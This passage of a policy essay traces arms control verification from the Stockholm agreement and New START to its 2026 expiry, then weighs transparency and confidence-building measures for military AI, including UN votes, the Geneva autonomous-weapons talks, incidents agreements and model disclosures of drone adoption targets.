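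Fixed thresholds gave armies a reason to stay just below them. Critics in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, complained that West Germany had cut its divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops and planned only four above the limit for 1987, down from seven. This could be seen as the rule working, since smaller exercises were less frightening. That is harder to argue about the 2017 Zapad exercise, for which Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required them to invite observers. Western officials believed that the true number was several times higher. Russia has also often used an exception for surprise exercises, which need no advance notice if the troops themselves have had none.

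The Stockholm agreement owed much to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985. The talks had begun in January 1984 but made little progress on inspections until after he took office. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, went to Stockholm to say that his country would accept inspections. The agreement was the first East-West arms control agreement since 1979, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*.

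The agreement may still have helped improve relations further. Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, writes that the measures "arguably" helped pave the way for conventional and nuclear disarmament. The timing is consistent with this. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, with far more intrusive inspections, and in 1990 the two alliances agreed to limit tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe. But Gorbachev could have wanted all three agreements for the same reasons, and Lundin himself emphasises the role of leaders. Stockholm probably made the later inspections easier to accept by showing Soviet officers that foreign inspectors could visit an exercise without doing any harm.

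In February 2022, as Russian troops gathered around its borders, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation. Russia did not give one within the 48 hours allowed and invaded less than two weeks later. The rules could not stop a government that had decided on war, but they put its refusal to explain on record. That refusal was evidence of Russia's intentions, although American intelligence agencies had already been warning of an invasion for weeks.

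### Nuclear missiles, from SALT to New START

American and Soviet limits on long-range nuclear weapons began with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Under the first agreements, signed in 1972, each side checked the other's compliance through "national technical means", mainly the satellites that had dispelled fears of a missile gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, treaties since the 1980s have also required the two sides to exchange data and admit inspectors. Negotiators also changed what the treaties counted.

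| Agreement | What it counted | Limit | How the sides checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | missile launchers | roughly those built or under construction | satellites and other national means |
| START I, 1991 | launchers, and an assumed number of warheads for each type | 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads | satellites, data, inspections, test data and a permanent watch at a missile factory |
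| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | warheads | 2,200 | no checks of its own |
| New START, 2010 | warheads actually on missiles, plus one for each bomber | 1,550 warheads | satellites, data, notifications and 18 inspections a year |

SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile, much as navies had built more cruisers after 1922. New START also left weapons uncounted, because it counted each bomber as one warhead. A bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so a fleet of 50 could carry up to 1,000 but would count as 50. The association calculates that New START's limit was 74 per cent below START I's, but the two treaties counted warheads differently, so that percentage is only a rough guide to the actual reduction in weapons.

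Under New START, each side declared twice a year how many warheads it had on its deployed missiles, in total and at each base. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, this notice replaced the permanent American presence at the factory, which Russia had refused to restore.

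The warhead count was the hardest to check because satellite images cannot show what is inside a missile's nose cone. Up to ten times a year, inspectors visited a base, learned how many warheads were on each missile there and picked one missile to examine. The hosts could cover the warheads but had to let the inspectors count them. Each side could also make eight inspections a year at sites for weapons that were not deployed. In 2011 each side used all 18 inspections, and by 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, an American government statement.

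Suppose a country put extra warheads on 30 of its 300 missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year, chosen at random. They would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year. If the country had overloaded only three missiles, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Ten inspections a year were therefore good at discouraging large violations, which would have mattered most, but much less good at finding small ones.

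### The suspension and what Washington still knew

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia did not allow them to resume. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, though it promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin said Russia would not return unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. The United States then withheld its own data, a step the U.S. State Department (2023) called a proportionate and reversible response.

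A country's estimate of a rival's forces usually gets worse when it loses information, but the United States could still estimate Russia's warhead numbers in 2024 without inspections or treaty data. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department judged with "high confidence" that Russia had made no large-scale breach of the limits that year. It thought Russia was probably close to 1,550 warheads and might have exceeded that number slightly for part of the year. The department added that some uncertainty would have remained even with inspections and data. In 1960, with no such treaty and few photographs, American officials overestimated the Soviet missile force many times over.

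The department still had years of earlier declarations to work from, but these become less useful as forces change. The United States has about 400 Minuteman III missiles, for example, each with one warhead but built to carry up to three. Without inspections, a cautious Russian planner could assume that they carry anywhere from 400 to 1,200 warheads.

### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its main limits for another year, and that President Trump had called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. Trump wanted a better treaty, and American officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks until the United States and Russia had made deep cuts.

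Six days after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits for as long as the United States did. An American official denied any "gentlemen's agreement" to do so, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. Each side therefore has to guess whether the other is still complying. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster if a race began. In October, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argued that the Trump administration would be right to add warheads, which suggests that it had not publicly done so.

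In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday", DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, a veteran campaigner for disarmament, pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, Britain and France have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

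The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's demand that the others cut first in his statement before the meeting, which was one small sign of movement. But Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, so China may not have dropped the demand.

A follow-on agreement would also need staff to carry it out, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that funding cuts at several American agencies have reduced the government's capacity to do so.

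### Did the nuclear treaties restrain anyone?

The first figures released under New START suggest that the treaty did not bring large cuts. In February 2011 Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads on 521 missiles and bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. It was already below the limits of 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, seven years before they took effect. The United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 missiles and bombers, so it had to remove 250 warheads. The treaty did not make Russia reduce its deployed forces, though it may have stopped Russia from expanding them later.

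Costlow argues that earlier nuclear agreements also reflected political changes that had already happened. In his view, President Reagan's approach to arms control hardly changed between 1983 and 1987, and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible because Gorbachev had replaced his predecessors.

Inspections under New START continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and its relations with the United States became very bad, stopping only with the pandemic in 2020. Both governments evidently still valued the information. When Russia suspended the treaty, it blamed the war in Ukraine and Western nuclear policy, and did not claim that inspections had stopped being useful.

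The three years after the suspension are harder to interpret. If Russia stayed close to the limit without inspections, the inspections may have contributed less to its restraint than their supporters thought. Russia may also have held back because it feared that American satellites would notice a large build-up, or because it did not want to start an arms race while paying for a war.

### Two weaker measures

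The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take photographs. Host-country officials rode along, both sides approved the cameras, and any member could obtain the pictures. Members made more than 1,500 flights. The treaty mainly helped countries without good satellites, since the United States and Russia could see most of the same things from space. The United States withdrew in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia left a year later. The other members remain, but the treaty no longer covers the two countries with the most to observe.

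The United Nations asks governments for military information but does not check it. Since 1980 it has invited them to report their military spending, and since 1991 it has collected figures on exports and imports of heavy weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft, for its Register of Conventional Arms. If both the exporter and the importer report a transfer, comparing their figures can reveal a false report by either one. More than 100 governments contributed to the register in its peak years, but participation later fell sharply. The UN does not ask governments to include planned purchases in either report.

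China stopped reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms for most of a decade from the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan there. China gave a similar reason for not following up on its 2023 nuclear talks with the United States. In both cases, it stopped exchanging information because of a dispute unrelated to the information's accuracy.

### What the successful measures had in common

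Most of the stronger measures dealt with things that outsiders could count, such as battleships, troops and missiles. Counting made it possible to identify violations, but it also let governments see what they could do without breaking the rules. Heavy cruisers, extra warheads on each missile and an exercise of 12,700 troops all followed from how negotiators had defined the total. The rules on behaviour at sea avoided this problem because they didn't count anything, but two captains could disagree about whether a ship had stayed far enough away.

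In each case governments could also check without relying entirely on the other side's honesty, whether through a naval attaché at a shipyard, a crew with a camera or a satellite. Inspectors were most useful for what these could not detect, such as the number of warheads on a missile. The failed Anglo-German talks before 1914 suggest that countable weapons alone were not enough, because Britain had no reliable way to check inside German shipyards. Drones and AI software would be harder to count than dreadnoughts.

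A shared fear of accidents mattered less consistently. It was central to the agreement on incidents at sea, and fear that an exercise would be misread motivated the rules for armies in Europe. The signatories of the 1922 naval treaty were more afraid of the cost of an arms race, and of losing it, than of accidents. Britain and Germany also had reason to fear the cost, but their talks failed over British neutrality. A shared danger helped when both sides could reduce it without first settling a larger dispute.

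The agreement on incidents at sea has outlasted New START partly because the navies kept it narrow. They discussed dangerous manoeuvres once a year and left Afghanistan, and later Ukraine, to others. The agreement also required very little of them, since neither navy had to give up a ship or let foreigners into a base. Arms limits require much more, and presidents who have to defend those limits at home can more easily use them to put pressure on a rival over other issues.

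## Transparency measures proposed and agreed for military AI

Governments that want to reassure each other about military AI have mostly made promises about how they will use it, and they seldom publish how much of it they have. This is because software can change soon after it is inspected, whereas a New START inspector who counted the covered warheads on a missile could be fairly sure that the number would be the same the next morning.

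### Why software is hard to count

An army with 10,000 remotely piloted drones could use one software update to make them all choose their own targets, provided that each already had a camera and a powerful enough computer. The drones would look the same and their number would not change. Copying the software onto another 10,000 drones would cost almost nothing. By contrast, a German battleship took about three years to build, which gave British analysts time to notice it.

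Much military AI also runs on equipment that has other uses. Software that plans attacks can run on the same servers as software that plans deliveries, so an analyst can learn very little from a satellite picture of the building that houses them.

Hardware sometimes gives a clue to whether a drone needs its operator's approval to attack, as the missing radio parts did in Russia's V2U drones. But a drone with a working radio may still attack without waiting for approval.

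Letting inspectors examine the software would not settle the matter either. A machine-learning model consists of numbers that a computer has adjusted using examples, and nobody can predict from them how the model will behave in every situation. Inspectors would have to test it, and the host would have good reason to refuse, because tests that show when the software recognises a tank also show which paint, smoke or decoy makes it miss one. Counting the warheads on a missile does not create this problem, since the number does not help anyone shoot the missile down.

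### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. More than 50 governments, most of them American allies or partners, have endorsed it. China and Russia have not. The declaration calls on states to review whether their AI weapons are legal, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections or call on states to disclose figures.

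Such promises would reassure a rival only if it believed that the testing took place. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum makes this harder to believe, because the declaration is not law and his Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not, according to Reuters. This declaration was more concrete than the earlier documents, which may have discouraged some governments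 from signing.

### Votes at the United Nations

South Korea and the Netherlands also lead a yearly UN resolution on military AI. The United States voted for it in 2024 but against it in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the resolution could lead to a regime for "centralized control over a critical technology". In the full General Assembly that December, 167 states voted in favour and five voted against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Five others abstained. China neither voted against the resolution nor abstained, according to the United Nations.

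The resolution was mild. It mainly arranged a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, after which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to write a factual summary. Delegates discussed ideas ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend and that Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding. The delegates agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful.

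In October, 171 states voted in committee for the third version of the resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. An information exchange would fit naturally into this dialogue. One possible model is the yearly reports on forces and budgets under the Vienna Documents, but European governments agreed to those only after years of talks about military exercises.

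| Measure | States in favour | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | more than 50 | launched it | no | no |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | about 60 | yes | no | no |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | 167 | against | did not oppose or abstain | against |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | no | no | no |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 | against | did not oppose | against |

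The United States once led this diplomacy but now resists most of it. It objects to international control rather than to publishing figures, since the Pentagon releases more detail about its drone purchases than China does about any comparable programme.

China's position is less clear. It has not joined the American declaration, and it has not signed a REAIM text since 2023, but unlike the United States, it has not voted against the UN resolutions. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. The features it listed for unacceptable weapons included being impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so China would give up little by accepting the ban. The UN resolutions also do not require China to reveal how many autonomous weapons it has.

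### One night in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. They have not added one since 2003. All 128 parties have to agree, so any of them can block a decision.

In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the committees at the convention's November conference, proposed 15 days of negotiations on an AI weapons treaty in each of the next two years. Seven countries wanted to move faster and have a draft ready in 2027. On 29 October 163 states voted for a UN resolution urging the convention's members to begin negotiations, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition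 of campaign groups, the previous year's resolution had listed "the risk of an emerging arms race" among its concerns.

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. Delegates then spent most of the week weakening the proposal in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the changes.

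| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | negotiations on a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
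| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Under the final text, a group of experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss had a point, because the experts now have to produce a text, but Russia and the United States can still block it.

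Many campaigners want to negotiate elsewhere, in a forum where no state would have a veto. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines this way, and most countries joined it, though the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain its members and stigmatise the worst weapons, but it would do much less to stop the three largest military powers from misreading each other.

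Even a weak agreement could help readers interpret adoption targets if it defined an autonomous weapon. Analysts could then at least ask whether a government's "autonomous" drones met the definition.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, and both affirmed the need for a human being to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only relevant agreement between the American and Chinese leaders, and it is a single sentence with no agreed definitions or way to check compliance.

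Neither leader gave up anything by agreeing to this, since few heads of government would want to let a machine make that decision. The promise was not binding, but it was easy to believe because both men had an interest in keeping it.

The greater danger probably arises before the decision. If software reports incoming missiles and recommends responding within six minutes, a president who approves has technically kept control. In 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than the two leaders and demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command and communications system. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Britain voted against.

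An American official could defend both the statement in Lima and the vote in New York, because human control of a launch is a narrower commitment than human control of everything connected with it. But the vote suggests that the United States is unlikely to accept the wider commitment soon. The Shenzhen dialogue on nuclear risks would be an obvious place to repeat the narrower commitment and add Russia to it.

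### An incidents agreement for uncrewed vehicles

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out the best-known list of confidence-building measures for military AI in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS report. They started from the interest that even rivals share in avoiding a war neither intends. Their proposals include talks between armed forces, more openness about testing, markings on autonomous vehicles, off-limits areas for those vehicles, and strict human control over nuclear launches. The most specific proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

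Uncrewed vehicles have already been involved in such incidents. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while its ship was trying to recover it, and China returned it five days later. In March 2023, a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and its operators had to bring it down in the water. Nobody was aboard either drone, which probably made it easier for the United States to respond calmly but may also have made the Chinese and Russian crews more willing to take the risk.

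People controlled the Reaper remotely. If software had been flying it, the Russians might also have had to guess whether a sudden turn was an order, a fault or a reaction to their own aircraft. Captains at sea can radio each other to ask what is happening. An agreement on autonomous vehicles would need a substitute for this, such as a channel to the headquarters responsible for the vehicle.

The navies' yearly review of incidents would also need to change. Officers can ask a captain why he turned, but if software steers the vehicle, they would have to rely on its logs, which the owner would want to keep secret. The owner could agree to release only the vehicle's position, speed and commands for the minutes around a collision. These records would usually show what the vehicle did without revealing how it recognises targets.

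Software could follow rules of this kind more consistently than sailors do, because every boat with the same software will keep the safe distance engineers have programmed. But a mistake in the software would also spread to every boat, so a fleet could repeat the same dangerous manoeuvre many times before anyone found the cause.

### Marks and test results

An autonomous vehicle could show a particular light or broadcast a signal to let others know that software is steering it. A nearby captain would then have less reason to treat odd behaviour as an insult. Neither would reveal anything about the software itself, which makes this one of the less demanding proposals.

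A signal showing whether a vehicle is autonomous would have to change during many missions, because many vehicles switch between remote and autonomous control. A government could also mark a remotely steered boat as autonomous, order it to harass a rival's ship and then blame the software. The incidents agreement Horowitz and Scharre propose could reduce this temptation if it made the owner responsible for whatever a vehicle did, whether or not a person was steering. In a war, both sides would probably turn the signals off.

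Exchanging information about test procedures would address Scharre's worry about rushed testing. Each side has a reason to want the other's AI to be reliable, because a rival's faulty drone could start a crisis as easily as its own. Governments could disclose how many hours of testing a system needs, in what weather and against how much jamming, and who has to approve it, without disclosing the results. A rival could learn that untested swarms are not allowed near its ships, but not which tests a swarm had failed.

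A written procedure does not prove that anyone follows it, as the V-22 case showed. Inviting foreign officers to watch a test, an approach modeled on the rules for army exercises, would be more convincing. However, the host would choose the test and would be unlikely to pick one it expected to go badly.

### Chips and sealed records

Recent technical work on verification has concentrated on data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes several largely independent ways to check how a country develops and runs its largest AI models. Some rely on security features built into the chips, some on separate devices attached to the chips, and others on people, such as protected whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues caution that some of the technology does not exist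 yet and that some of the rest is untested against a determined opponent.

Methods proposed for checking compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips might one day show whether a country was training a huge model to plan military campaigns. But a drone that recognises a vehicle needs only a small computer, and neither side would let the other attach a monitor to each drone.

An older proposal, made in 2013 by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suits individual weapons better. They suggested that militaries keep a sealed record of each attack to show that a person had approved it. The military would store the video, the operator's commands and the time, then calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record at all. It would hand over only the fingerprint. If someone later accused the military of letting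 a machine choose the target, it could open that one record, and inspectors could confirm that it matched the fingerprint.

This would protect secrets, because nearly all the files would stay closed, and it would stop an army from rewriting a record after a scandal. But it could not stop an army from faking a record before sealing it, or from failing to make one. Inspectors could sometimes catch missing records by comparing the times and places of known attacks with the list of fingerprints, though in a war like Ukraine's, with hundreds of thousands of drone missions a month, they could check very few of the missions.

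### Public trackers

The most informative disclosures so far come from national measures, such as the Pentagon's Drone Dominance tracker and the British defence ministry's coming reports to Parliament, rather than from international agreements.

These measures exist mainly because legislators and companies want to know where the money is going. No rival had to agree to them, and Russia could not block them in Geneva. The Pentagon can stop updating its tracker at any time, whereas a state that leaves a treaty usually has to give notice and reasons.

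The tracker leaves out much that a foreign analyst would want to know, including which models can recognise a target by themselves and how many drones remain after training. A Chinese analyst could use it to work out the maximum number of drones the programme might have supplied, but not how many are ready for use.

### A vague target rewritten

Suppose a defence ministry announces that "30 per cent of the army's combat power will be AI-enabled by 2030". The ministry could meet this target by buying hundreds of robot tanks or by putting AI gunsights in crewed tanks. It could replace its announcement with the five items below.

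| Item | What the ministry publishes | Misreading it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The target covers armed ground vehicles of over one tonne with no person aboard. It excludes supply robots and flying drones. | An analyst counts a robot that carries food as a robot tank. |
| Denominator | By the end of 2030 there will be 600 such vehicles among 2,000 armed ground vehicles, crewed and uncrewed. | An analyst applies the 30 per cent to all equipment, soldiers or missions. |
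| Starting point | On 1 January 2027 the army had 40 among 1,900. | A translator turns the goal into an accomplished fact, or old vehicles under a new name look like growth. |
| Level of autonomy | Software drives the vehicles and suggests targets. A person approves every attack. | A journalist reports that the machines will decide whom to kill. |
| Progress count | Twice a year, the ministry gives the numbers ordered, delivered, accepted and in service. | A headline presents orders as vehicles at the front. |

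The denominator could make the largest difference. If the army had 12,000 vehicles including lorries, a rival that applied 30 per cent to all of them would expect 3,600 robots, six times the real plan. The ministry should give the number of robots as well as the share, because it could otherwise reach 30 per cent without buying any, by scrapping crewed vehicles until its 40 robots were part of a fleet of only 133.

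The progress count would let outsiders update their estimates. At a steady pace, the army would need to add 140 vehicles a year and would have 250 by July 2028. If the ministry reported at that point that 400 were ordered, 210 delivered, 170 accepted and 150 in service, a rival could see that the programme was about 100 vehicles behind but had many more on the way. If the ministry reported only "400", the programme would appear to be well ahead.

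The level of autonomy would be the hardest item for outsiders to check, because the ministry could change it overnight. The ministry could promise, say, 42 days' notice before allowing any vehicle to attack without approval, as European armies give before a large exercise. Outsiders could not confirm that it had kept the promise. But if a soldier, an engineer or a wreck revealed a breach, the ministry's later figures would lose much of their credibility, which gives it some reason to be honest.

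All five items would fit on half a page, but writing them could be difficult because the ministry would first have to decide what its original target meant. Vague wording often lets the services, the minister and the companies each support a different plan.

### Alarm, secrecy and false figures

Clearer figures can lead a rival to spend more if it had underestimated the other side's forces. Suppose the rival buys one anti-tank launcher for every five robots it expects, and a disclosure leads it to expect 600. If it had previously expected 3,600, it would cut its purchase from 720 launchers to 120. If it had dismissed the target as a boast and expected only 100, it would raise its purchase from 20 to 120. Rivals sometimes guess too low, as the Pentagon did with China's nuclear stockpile.

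This affects which states will want to disclose. In 1960 the Soviet Union could have calmed American fears by revealing how few missiles it had, but Khrushchev preferred those fears to revealing that his country was weak. A state that is bluffing has the most reason to keep its numbers vague, although its figures would often do the most to calm a rival.

Publishing some figures would help an enemy. If a small country announced that it had 400 interceptor missiles, an attacker would know to send more than 400 drones. Replicator's managers kept the program's quantities secret for a similar reason. Ukraine has a stronger reason to hide how many of its robots have reached the front, and a sensible disclosure rule would not apply during a war.

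In peacetime a government can often leave out details that would be dangerous to disclose. The example disclosure omits the robots' bases, radio frequencies, range and software faults, and the ministry could delay publishing each count by six months. The Pentagon evidently decided that the numbers and prices of its small drones were safe to release. A total is more sensitive when the stock is small and has one obvious purpose, as with the interceptors. A ministry might publish only upper and lower limits for those, or give the total only to its parliament's defence committee.

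Governments can also publish false counts, but these are harder to maintain if many people outside the ministry know parts of the truth. Each Drone Dominance manufacturer, for instance, knows how many drones it shipped. Budgets, contracts and auditors' reports provide further checks. A ministry that publishes every six months also has to keep each false count consistent with the earlier ones.

These checks are much weaker in China and Russia, where companies and legislators are unlikely to contradict the defence ministry in public. American planners would therefore probably treat a Chinese figure as a minimum, while Chinese planners could compare an American figure with several other sources. Some American officials will see this imbalance as a reason not to publish unless China does the same. But China can already find much of the information in budget documents and the trade press, mixed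 with exaggerations and errors that a single official count could correct.
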